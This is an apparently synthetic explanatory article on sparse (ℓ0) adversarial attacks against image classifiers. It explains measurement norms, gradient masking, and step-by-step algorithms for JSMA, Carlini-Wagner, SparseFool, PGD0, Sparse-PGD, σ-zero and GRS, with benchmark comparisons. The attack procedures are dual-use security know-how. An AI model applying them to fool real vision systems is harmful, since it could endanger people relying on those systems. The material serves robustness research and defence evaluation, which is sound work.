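# Sparse (ℓ0) Attacks on Image Classifiers and the Defences of Bafna et al. and Schott et al. (ABS and Binary-ABS)

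## What a few-pixel attack is and how its size is measured

A sparse attack, or ℓ0 attack, makes an image classifier err by changing only a few pixels, each by as much as the attacker likes. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "7" or "frog". Classifiers can be very accurate on ordinary images and still mislabel images that someone has deliberately altered, which researchers call adversarial examples. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example as an input built to cause a mistake even though it still looks like a valid input to a person.

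A sparse attack changes only a few pixels but may flip them from black to white, so the result looks like a clean image with specks of dust on it. Most other attacks spread a faint change over the whole image. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, point to physical counterparts of sparse attacks, such as broken pixels in an LED screen and stickers on a road sign.

Most of the experiments use two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST consists of greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. Each of the 784 pixels is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and most are very near one end or the other. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. MNIST is easy by modern standards, but it is still used here because it is the one image task on which researchers have achieved strong robustness to several kinds of attack.

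Three names often turn up beside sparse attacks and are easy to mistake for attacks themselves: the sparse Fourier method of Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), and ABS and Binary-ABS, both from Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. All three are *defences*. The sparse Fourier method tries to remove corrupted pixels before classification, and the two ABS models ask which digit's generative model best explains the image. The confusion is understandable, because of how people lay out their results. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, print a table with columns for "ℓ0 Sparse", Binary-ABS, ABS, "ℓ∞ PGD" and "ℓ2 PGD". PGD is the best-known attack in the field, so the row reads like a list of attacks. In fact every column is a classifier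 under test. "ℓ0 Sparse" is the sparse Fourier defence, and "ℓ∞ PGD" is a network that learned from images PGD had produced. (Schott and colleagues did also invent two attacks, Pointwise and Latent Descent, which doesn't help.)

### Three ways to size a change

An attacker with no limits could replace the whole image, and nobody would count that as a flaw in the classifier. So every attack comes with a budget, the largest change it may make, and a budget needs a unit. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes, one number per pixel. The three common units are

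$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed. ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. (Strictly, ℓ0 isn't a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count where it was, but everyone calls it one.)

Two changes to an MNIST image show how far apart these units are.

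| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 25 black pixels white | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Shift all 784 pixels by 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |

Which of the two changes is bigger depends on the norm. The second is about thirty times as large as the first in ℓ0, less than a third as large in ℓ∞, and within a factor of two of it in ℓ2. An ℓ0 budget of 30 pixels therefore allows only the first change, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows only the second. A classifier that withstands every change within one budget may have been tested on few of the changes that another budget allows.

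The ℓ0 count also doesn't depend on how much each pixel changes. Changing a pixel from 0 to 0.01 adds one to the count, the same as changing it from 0 to 1, so a sensible sparse attacker sets pixels to extreme values.

All three budgets rest on the assumption that a small enough change leaves the true label unchanged. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) provides some evidence for this with pixel counts. It reports a study of 349 people, nearly all of whom still recognised images with up to 5.61% of the pixels distorted (44 pixels on MNIST and 57 on CIFAR-10). At 14.29% (112 and 146 pixels), 90% of them still could. These results support the assumption for distortion in general, but less so for an attacker who picks the pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) conceded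 that no distance of this sort matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

On colour images, the measured size of a sparse attack depends on whether pixels or channels are counted. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, so it has 3,072 entries. Zhong and Liu count a pixel as changed if any of its channels has changed. The *Foolbox* software library (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) instead computes ℓ0 as the number of entries that differ between two vectors, so it counts channels. The two counts can differ by a factor of three. A budget of 24 pixels lets an attacker change up to 72 entries, while a budget of 24 entries allows changes to all three channels of only eight pixels, or to one channel in each of 24 pixels. Comparing two sparse-attack results on CIFAR-10 therefore first requires checking which count each uses. On MNIST, which is greyscale,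 the two counts agree.

### PGD and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for an attack within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. A neural network is trained by adjusting it to lower a loss $L$, a number that is small when the network confidently gives the right label and large when it doesn't. PGD keeps the network fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. It finds the direction in which to change the image from the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which is, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel got a little brighter.

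For ℓ∞, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the update

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\infty\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\alpha$ is the step size. Only the sign of the gradient matters because, when every pixel may change by the same amount, the best step changes each one by the full amount in the direction that increases the loss. The projection $\Pi_\infty$ then returns any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value.

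For ℓ2 the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\alpha$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_2\left(x_t + \alpha \,\frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_2}\right).$$

Pixels with large gradients now move more than the rest. If the total change is longer than $\varepsilon$, the projection scales it all down by the same factor. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats the step tens or hundreds of times.

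An ℓ0 budget is less suited to this procedure because it is not convex. If two adversarial images each alter ten pixels of the original, with none in common, the image halfway between them alters twenty and exceeds a ten-pixel budget. Zhong and Liu attribute the weak results of plain PGD on sparse attacks to this non-convexity. The search must find which pixels to change as well as how to change them.

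Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step the trainer attacks the current images, then adjusts the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $S$ for the budget. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. On MNIST they used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Their ordinary network, 99.2% accurate on clean images, had dropped to 6.4% under a single gradient-sign step. The adversarially trained one scored 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they ran. CIFAR-10 proved much harder: 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack, with a budget of 8 on the scale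 from 0 to 255.

A network trained this way is an ℓ∞-trained classifier, and classifiers can also be ℓ2-trained or ℓ1-trained. ℓ1 adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. Its budget is convex and tends to favour sparse changes, so it is often used in place of ℓ0, though Zhong and Liu warn that an attack within an ℓ1 budget need not be sparse.

### Scoring a classifier under attack

The two usual scores are robust accuracy and median adversarial distance. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest possible attack within a fixed budget. Median adversarial distance is based on the smallest change to each image that causes an error. The median of those sizes is the budget at which an attacker can make the classifier mislabel half the test images.

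Suppose five test images need changes of 0, 6, 9, 15 and infinitely many pixels to be misclassified. Schott et al. assign a distance of 0 to an image that the classifier already gets wrong and infinity to one on which every attack fails. The median distance is 9 pixels. Robust accuracy at a budget of 12 pixels is 40%, because two of the five images need more than 12 changed pixels.

Schott and colleagues report both scores, with budgets of 12 pixels for ℓ0, 1.5 for ℓ2 and 0.3 for ℓ∞. They trust the median more because it requires no choice of threshold. That choice can change which classifier scores better. In their ℓ∞ tests, the network of Mądry and colleagues beats Binary-ABS at 0.3, the budget used in its training, but clearly loses to it at 0.35. The median doesn't describe the tails of the distribution, though, so a classifier could have a respectable median and still fail on a third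 of its images after a change to one pixel.

Either score also depends on what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses everything, including the network's parameters and gradients. A score-based attack uses only the network's output scores, and can estimate a gradient by changing a pixel slightly and measuring how the scores change. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends testing defences in the white-box setting, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. It is unwise to assume the network's inner workings will stay hidden from attackers.

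### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robust accuracy depends on the worst change within the budget, but there are usually too many possible changes to try them all. There are about $10^{26}$ ways to choose 12 pixels out of 784, even before choosing their new values. Changing a single grey pixel is an exception, since 784 positions times 255 new values gives only about 200,000 images, which a computer can check. In practice, researchers run the attacks they have and report what those find. The true robust accuracy can therefore be lower than the measured one but never higher, and the same is true of the median distance.

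In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, running PGD with more steps and more starts modestly lowered the accuracy of the same MNIST network under the same perturbation budget. Accuracy was 93.2% with 40 steps from one random start and 89.3% with 100 steps and twenty starts.

Schott and colleagues found a much larger overestimate of robustness. PGD had suggested that this ℓ∞-trained network had a median ℓ2 distance above 5. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions and no gradients, found adversarial examples at a median distance of 1.4.

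That result looks odd because a white-box attacker can do everything a decision-based attacker can and also use the gradients, which should have helped. When they don't, the likely explanation is gradient masking, where the model looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial images that exist. Suppose, for example, that a classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Changing a pixel from 0.10 to 0.11 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the pixel. Yet raising it to 0.51 would change its rounded value from 0 to 1. Masking can also arise without such a step. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that ℓ∞ training on MNIST produces networks whose gradients mislead attacks in other norms, which fits the gap between 5 and 1.4.

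Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. They also list warning signs:

- one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps;
- attacks without gradients beat attacks with them;
- random guessing finds adversarial images that PGD misses;
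- a larger budget doesn't help the attacker;
- an attack with no budget at all still fails on some images.

The last is the most telling, since an attacker with no limits can replace the whole image. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a model is free of gradient masking, though. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, when some masked models show none of the signs.

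The better remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed against the whole defended system, including any preprocessing. Against the rounding classifier, the attacker only needs to ignore the rounding step when computing the gradient, while still rounding as usual to compute the label. Athalye and colleagues used a general version of this trick. But a test described as adaptive can still be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defences it examined, including the sparse Fourier defence, even though the inventors of almost all of them had run adaptive tests.

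An attacker needs to find only one adversarial image within the budget, while a defender has to show that none exists. Without a mathematical proof, the defender can only report that serious attempts to find one have failed.

### Two linear classifiers with opposite weaknesses

A classifier that is hard to fool in one norm may be easy to fool in another, even when the attacks are perfect. A linear classifier shows why, and we can work out the best attack on it by hand.

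Let the classifier compute a score $w \cdot x + b$, with one weight per pixel, and give the right answer as long as the score is positive. Take an MNIST image with a score of 1.95. This is the margin, the amount the attacker must remove. Assume also that each pixel can move by up to 1 in the harmful direction. (That is generous to the attacker, since a white pixel can't get any whiter.)

The best ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, according to lecture notes from MIT CSAIL. The best ℓ0 attack changes only the pixels with the largest weights and moves each as far as its allowed range permits.

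The even classifier has 784 weights of 0.1, which sum to 78.4. An ℓ∞ change of 1.95/78.4, or about 0.025, is enough to fool it and is too small to see. A sparse attack lowers the score by only 0.1 per pixel, so it needs 20 pixels. The concentrated classifier has ten weights of 1 and 774 weights of 0.01, which sum to 17.74. It withstands ℓ∞ changes up to about 0.11, more than four times as much, but a sparse attack can fool it by changing two of the heavily weighted pixels, which lowers the score by 2.

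| Weights | ℓ∞ change needed | ℓ2 change needed | Pixels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 of 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.70 | 20 |
| 10 of 1 and 774 of 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 2 |

The two classifiers are almost equally robust in ℓ2. Someone who tested only in ℓ∞ would pick the concentrated classifier, which has a tenth of the other's resistance to sparse attacks.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, turn this into a rule for training. Against a sparse attacker, whose changes they measure with ℓ1, the best training penalty is on the largest weight, which pushes the weights towards equality. Against ℓ∞ noise, the best penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero. They tested the rule for sparse attackers on spam filters and detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker wants to alter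 as few words or keywords as possible. The classifier trained with the largest-weight penalty degraded most slowly.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that in at least one simple task, even a nonlinear classifier can't resist both small ℓ∞ changes and changes concentrated in a few features. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with some fixed probability of at least one half. A large number $d$ of weak features each have mean $y\eta$, where $\eta$ is tiny, and noise of variance 1. A classifier that reads only $x_0$ resists small ℓ∞ changes but can be fooled by changing that one feature. Adding up the weak features instead protects against concentrated changes, but an ℓ∞ shift of $2\eta$ reverses the result. They show that no classifier can average less than 50% error over an ℓ∞ attack of size $2\eta$ and an ℓ1 attack of size 2, so none can do better than random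 guessing.

The ℓ∞ attacker can shift all the weak features of a +1 input by $-2\eta$, so that they indicate −1 while $x_0$ still tends to indicate +1. The other attacker can take a −1 input and flip only $x_0$. The two results have the same distribution, so whatever label the classifier gives, it is wrong for one of them. The flip changes only one feature, so the argument also holds for an ℓ0 budget of one.

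Tramèr and Boneh note that such distributions are far simpler than real images, but they also saw the trade-off in neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training against several kinds of attack at once usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against one. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) found that networks behave differently under ℓ0 and ℓ∞ attacks, and argues that testing only with ℓ∞ attacks may miss weaknesses that ℓ0 attacks would expose.

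## Attacks that use gradients to choose the pixels

Against a linear classifier, the attacker can simply change the pixels with the largest weights. A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel. The closest equivalent is the gradient, but it is reliable only for tiny changes to the current image, and sparse attacks make large ones. Most work on white-box sparse attacks has looked for ways to use the gradient despite this limitation.

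### Where ordinary PGD goes wrong

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest set of changes that fools a network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because pixels interact. Two changes that do nothing alone can fool the network together, so an attacker can't just rank the pixels one by one and change the highest-ranked ones.

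The projection is another problem for PGD. One gradient step changes almost every pixel a little. The ℓ2 projection keeps part of each change, but the projection onto the non-convex ℓ0 set keeps only the $k$ largest changes and resets the rest to zero, which discards most of the step.

Keeping only the largest changes after each gradient step tends to fix the choice of pixels early. Suppose the budget is two pixels and a step can change a pixel by at most 0.1. Pixels A and B have the largest gradients at the start, and after five steps each has changed by 0.5. The gradient has shifted by then, and changing pixel C would now help more than changing either A or B further. One step changes C by 0.1, but the projection keeps the larger changes to A and B and resets C to zero. Because this happens after every step, C can replace A or B only if a single step is large enough for its change to overtake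 one of theirs.

The gradient is also a poor guide to what a large change will do. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) works out how poor. Let $M$ be the margin, the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so that the attack succeeds once $M$ is negative. If the attacker changes one pixel by $v$, with one number per colour channel, the gradient $g$ at that pixel predicts that the margin will change by $g \cdot v$. The error of this prediction satisfies

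$$|\Delta M - g\cdot v| \;\le\; \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v\|_2^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{\lambda C}{2},$$

where $C$ is the number of channels and $\lambda$ limits how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel's value changes. With a change of 0.01, as in one step of an ℓ∞ attack, the squared term is 0.0001 and hardly matters. With a flip from black to white it is 1 per channel.

The paper also measured how accurate the predictions were on real networks, by stopping a search before its thousandth step and testing every pixel it could have added. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in the margin was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five networks for ImageNet, which has larger photographs (here 224 by 224 pixels), it was between −0.21 and 0.04, no better than guessing.

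### The attacks of 2016 to 2019

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from 2016, is one of the oldest sparse attacks on neural networks. It is a targeted attack, so the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. The attack computes a saliency map from the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class's score rises as each input value rises. A pixel is salient if changing it would raise the target class's score and lower the others. The attack changes the most salient pixels, recomputes the map, and repeats until the network outputs the target label. It has no step for undoing early changes that turn out to be useless.

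Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel and discarding them:

1. Run an ℓ2 attack that may change any pixel still in play, looking for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the network.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient there. The absolute value of the product estimates how much that pixel contributed.
3. Freeze the pixels that contributed least at their original values.
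4. Repeat until the ℓ2 attack fails, and return the last success.

Ranking pixels by the product of change and gradient is better than ranking them by the size of the change alone. A pixel that changed by 0.5 where the gradient is 0.01 contributed about 0.005, while one that changed by 0.1 where the gradient is 0.2 contributed about 0.02. The attack freezes the first pixel, although its change is five times as large. However, every round requires a complete ℓ2 attack, and the method is still greedy because it never unfreezes a pixel.

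SparseFool (2019) minimises the ℓ1 size of the change instead of the number of changed pixels. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes it as a sparse extension of DeepFool, an attack that looks for a nearby point across the decision boundary, where the network's label changes. SparseFool treats the boundary near the image as flat, which reduces the problem to attacking a linear classifier. The smallest ℓ1 change for a linear classifier alters the pixel with the largest weight until it reaches 0 or 1, then moves to the pixel with the next largest weight. Because real boundaries curve, the attack has to repeat the approximation and solve again.

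Its main weakness is that it doesn't enforce a pixel budget. When Zhong and Liu cut its changes down to 20 pixels per CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network still classified 17.5% of the test images correctly, while better attacks left none correctly classified. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, it changed a median of 463 and 469 of the 784 pixels on two robust MNIST networks, so its changes there were not sparse.

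PGD0 (2019) adapts PGD directly, following each gradient step with a projection onto the ℓ0 budget. According to *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025), it ranks pixels by the energy of their change, meaning the squares summed over the channels, and keeps the top $k$. Unlike SparseFool, it therefore respects a budget and counts whole pixels. But it still has the lock-in problem. Zhong and Liu found it very likely to get stuck at a local maximum, an image that no small step improves although better ones exist elsewhere, and *SegPAR* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to the non-convex budget.

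### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD avoids PGD0's lock-in by storing the choice of pixels separately from their values. It writes the change as

$$\delta = p \odot m,$$

where $p$ holds a proposed change for every pixel and channel, $m$ is a mask with a 1 at each of the $k$ chosen pixels and a 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Gradient steps can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so the attack also keeps a continuous score $\tilde m$ for every pixel and derives the mask from the scores. Let $s$ be the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$. After drawing $p$ and $\tilde m$ at random, the attack repeats these steps:

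1. Compute the loss at $x + p \odot m$, and $G$.
2. Update the values: $p \leftarrow \Pi\big(p + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_p)\big)$, where $\Pi$ keeps every value of $x+p$ between 0 and 1.
3. Update the scores: $\tilde m \leftarrow \tilde m + \beta\, g_m / \|g_m\|_2$, where $g_m = G \odot p \odot s'(\tilde m)$. Skip this if $\|g_m\|_2$ is below $2\times10^{-8}$.
4. Set $m$ to 1 at the $k$ pixels with the largest $s(\tilde m)$, and to 0 elsewhere.
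5. Stop if the network now errs. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, draw new scores $\tilde m$ at random.

On CIFAR-10 the step sizes are $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 8$. Step 2 is just the ℓ∞ version of PGD, since once the mask has settled which pixels count, each value may be anything in the permitted range. In step 3 the gradient ignores the top-$k$ selection, whose true derivative is zero almost everywhere. (Adaptive attacks use the same trick against a classifier that rounds its input.)

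Separate scores help with lock-in because an unused pixel's score can build up over several steps. In the example with pixels A, B and C, PGD0 reset C to zero after every step. Sparse-PGD keeps C's score while C is outside the mask and raises it at every step for which the gradient favours C, so the score eventually overtakes A's or B's.

The attack has two variants, which use different gradients for $p$. The projected variant takes $g_p = G \odot m$, so it adjusts the values of only the $k$ chosen pixels. The unprojected variant takes $g_p = G \odot s(\tilde m)$. Because the sigmoid is always positive and step 2 uses only the sign, this variant moves every pixel's value in the direction given by the sign of $G$. A pixel that later enters the mask therefore already has a sensible value. Zhong and Liu describe the projected variant as better at exploiting the current choice of pixels and the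 unprojected one as better at exploring others, and they recommend running both.

Step 5 is included because small changes in the scores usually leave their order, and so the mask, unchanged. The random restart matters a great deal. Zhong and Liu started from PGD0, added the components of the projected variant one at a time, and tested each version on an ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 20 pixels.

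| Version of the attack | Network's robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate values and mask | 58.0% |
| Mask derived from continuous scores | 33.9% |
| Random restarts of the scores | 18.1% |

Each row adds one piece to the version above it. Separating the values from the mask made the attack worse at first, and helped only once the mask was derived from continuous scores.

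Sparse-PGD is also fast enough to use in adversarial training, which was one of the reasons for designing it. In a timing test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, its two variants took 42 and 45 minutes, while SparseFool took 92 minutes and PGD0 took 750. The comparison with PGD0 somewhat overstates Sparse-PGD's speed advantage, because Zhong and Liu ran PGD0 once without a target and once for each of nine wrong labels, with five restarts.

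An attacker who can't see a network's gradients can run the attack on a substitute network and hope that the resulting images also fool the target. Zhong and Liu tried this with two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks of different designs and a budget of 20 pixels. Images made on one network fooled the other 40% to 57% of the time, compared with 51% to 65% for the network they were made on. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* nevertheless calls the transfer of such gradient attacks limited, and favours training a generator network to produce perturbations that transfer better.

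### σ-zero

Sparse-PGD needs a budget in advance. That suits robust accuracy, but the median adversarial distance requires the smallest change for each image. σ-zero, by Cinà and colleagues, looks for that smallest change directly. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y) + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma},$$

where $d$ is the number of input values, 3,072 on CIFAR-10, and $\sigma$ is a small constant, set to 0.001. The first term is the loss,

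$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = \max\Big(f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),\; 0\Big) + \mathbb{1}[\text{the network answers } y],$$

where $f_j$ is the network's score for class $j$. The first part is the margin, cut off at zero once the network errs. The second adds 1 while the answer is still right. The loss is therefore 0 for an adversarial image and at least 1 for any other.

The sum is a smooth approximation of the ℓ0 count. An exact count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient can't guide the optimisation. The ratio $\delta_i^2/(\delta_i^2+\sigma)$ rises gradually instead. With $\sigma = 0.001$, a change of 0.3 counts as $0.09/0.091 = 0.99$, almost a full changed value, while a change of 0.01 counts as $0.0001/0.0011 = 0.09$. The slope, which matters even more than the value, is about 16.5 at 0.01 and 0.07 at 0.3, so minimising the sum pushes the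 smaller change towards zero more than 200 times as strongly. This removes small changes and leaves large ones nearly alone, whereas ℓ1 pushes every change towards zero equally strongly.

Dividing by $d$ keeps the sum below 1, so every adversarial image scores lower than every image the network still classifies correctly. The attacker doesn't have to tune the balance between the two terms, whereas Carlini and Wagner's objective requires a computationally intensive search for the right balance on each image.

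Even a strong pull leaves many changes very small without making them exactly zero, and each of those still adds one to the true count. So σ-zero also deletes every change below a threshold $\tau$, and it moves the threshold as it goes. It starts with $\delta = 0$, a step size $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.3$, then repeats these steps, normally 1,000 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective with respect to $\delta$, and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
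2. Subtract $\eta$ times this gradient from $\delta$, then clip so that every value of $x + \delta$ stays between 0 and 1.
3. Set every entry of $\delta$ smaller in size than $\tau$ to zero.
4. Reduce $\eta$ along a cosine curve.
5. If the network errs on $x + \delta$, raise $\tau$ by $0.01\eta$. Otherwise lower it by the same amount.
6. If the network errs and $\delta$ has fewer non-zero entries than the best change so far, store it.

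While the network classifies the image correctly, the margin mostly guides the attack, and the falling threshold lets more changes through. Once the network misclassifies the image, the margin's gradient vanishes and only the smooth count guides the attack, so it removes changes. If it removes too many, the network classifies the image correctly again, and the attack goes back to letting more changes through. The ICLR version of *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a photograph of a frog. The network still classifies the photograph as a frog with 2,813 values changed, later as a chameleon with 1,381 changed, and finally as a chameleon with only 52 changed.

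σ-zero deals with lock-in through its step size. An entry at zero has to move by at least $\tau$ in one step to survive, and no step is longer than $\eta$. New entries get in easily at the start, when $\eta$ is near 1. Later few can, unless the threshold has dropped as well.

Most of the sparsity comes from the threshold. On one CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 values. When Cinà and colleagues removed the threshold but kept the smooth count, the median rose to 3,070. Removing the scaling in step 1 instead raised the median from 32 to 65. Fixing the threshold at 0.3 or changing its starting value made almost no difference.

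### How σ-zero compared with its rivals

Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly against networks with some adversarial training. They counted changed channel values rather than changed pixels. σ-zero's closest competitors at finding the smallest change were the Fast Minimum Norm attack (FMN), which is quick, and the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back towards the original.

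For each attack, the table gives the share of images on which it fooled the classifier by changing at most 24 values, its median ℓ0, and its average time per image in seconds.

| Network | FMN | Brendel & Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 51%, 24, 0.22 | 29%, 89, 0.71 | 98%, 9, 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 49%, 26, 0.59 | 66%, 16, 4.68 | 77%, 11, 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1-trained | 27%, 52, 0.24 | 36%, 34, 5.28 | 39%, 32, 0.43 |
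| ImageNet, ℓ∞-trained | 40%, 58, 4.28 | 47%, 31, 178 | 51%, 23, 5.72 |

σ-zero found the smallest changes in all four cases, at close to FMN's speed. Its lead over Brendel & Bethge is sometimes thin, as on the ℓ1-trained network, and there the real gain is time. Cinà and colleagues put the speed-up at 10 times on one CIFAR-10 network and 100 times on one ImageNet network, though their own timings work out at about 7 and 74.

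Images that a network already misclassifies count as successes with zero pixels changed. This adds the same amount to every attack's success rate, about 13 percentage points on the ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network, so the ranking is fair but the success rates are inflated. On two of the ImageNet networks, the median number of changed pixels is 0 for every attack because the networks misclassify at least half of the sample before any attack.

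With 100 iterations instead of 1,000, σ-zero still fooled every network on every image when the number of changes was unlimited. FMN fooled the ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network on only 44% of images. Failure without a limit on the attack's size is one of the signs of an unreliable test, so σ-zero's consistency is an advantage. However, it didn't always find the smallest changes in such a short run. On the same network, its median number of changes was 43, compared with 37 for Brendel & Bethge's attack.

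The comparison with fixed-budget attacks was closer. Cinà and colleagues stopped σ-zero as soon as it met the budget, and gave Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, twice as many iterations because each one takes less computation. They report that σ-zero won in 17 of 18 configurations, but their figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 show a few more narrow losses than that implies. Unprojected Sparse-PGD beat it on an ℓ1-trained network at all three budgets, by 0.2 to 1.9 points, and Sparse-RS beat it by 0.8 points on one MNIST network at a budget of 24 values. On ImageNet, σ-zero won every comparison, often by around ten points.

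Cinà and colleagues also cite a benchmark of more than 100 gradient attacks, in which σ-zero nearly matched the combined result of all the attacks. Several of these researchers also worked on the benchmark, so it is not fully independent.

### When the budget counts pixels

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) found Sparse-PGD stronger than σ-zero when both attacks ran for 10,000 iterations with budgets in whole pixels. In all 13 CIFAR-10 tests, the better variant of Sparse-PGD left fewer images correctly classified than σ-zero did. One ℓ∞-trained network, attacked with a budget of 20 pixels, still classified 10.0% of images correctly under Sparse-PGD and 23.4% under σ-zero. The ImageNet results were mixed, with σ-zero ahead on two of the five networks.

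One ImageNet network, the ℓ∞-trained XCiT-S12, appears in both studies, but a different attack was stronger in each. When the attacks could change 100 channel values, σ-zero fooled the network on 78.8% of images and projected Sparse-PGD on 66.3%. When they could change 50 pixels, the network still classified 37.2% of images correctly under σ-zero, but only 30.5% under projected Sparse-PGD.

This is more likely due to the unit of counting than to the longer runs, since Cinà and colleagues had also tried 5,000 iterations and σ-zero kept a lead of 11 points on the same network. A pixel budget counts a pixel once, however many of its channels change. σ-zero's objective penalises each channel separately, which discourages changes to a chosen pixel's second and third channels, while Sparse-PGD's mask chooses whole pixels and lets all three channels change. If this explanation is right, neither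 attack is stronger in general, and an evaluation should use the attack designed for the unit it counts.

The same paper proposes a new attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which takes the gradient's unreliability as its starting point. Its authors describe every sparse attack as a local search with two parts: a way of proposing the next set of pixels, and a rule for accepting the proposal. PGD0 and Sparse-PGD accept every step, whether or not it made things better. GRS lets the gradient make suggestions and then checks each one:

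1. For each unused pixel, use the gradient to predict how much the margin would fall if every channel went to 0 or 1, whichever the gradient's sign favours.
2. For each pixel in use, predict how much it currently contributes.
3. Draw a few pixels to add and equally many to drop, at random but with better odds for those that the predictions favour.
4. Run the network on the new image, and keep the swap only if the loss improves for the attacker.
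5. After a failed swap, don't propose the same pixels again until another swap succeeds (or too few pixels are left to choose from).

The random draw follows the ranking loosely for additions and closely for removals, because the gradient is a much better guide to which pixels to remove than to which to add. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing a pixel on four robust ImageNet networks, and 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one on the five ImageNet networks.

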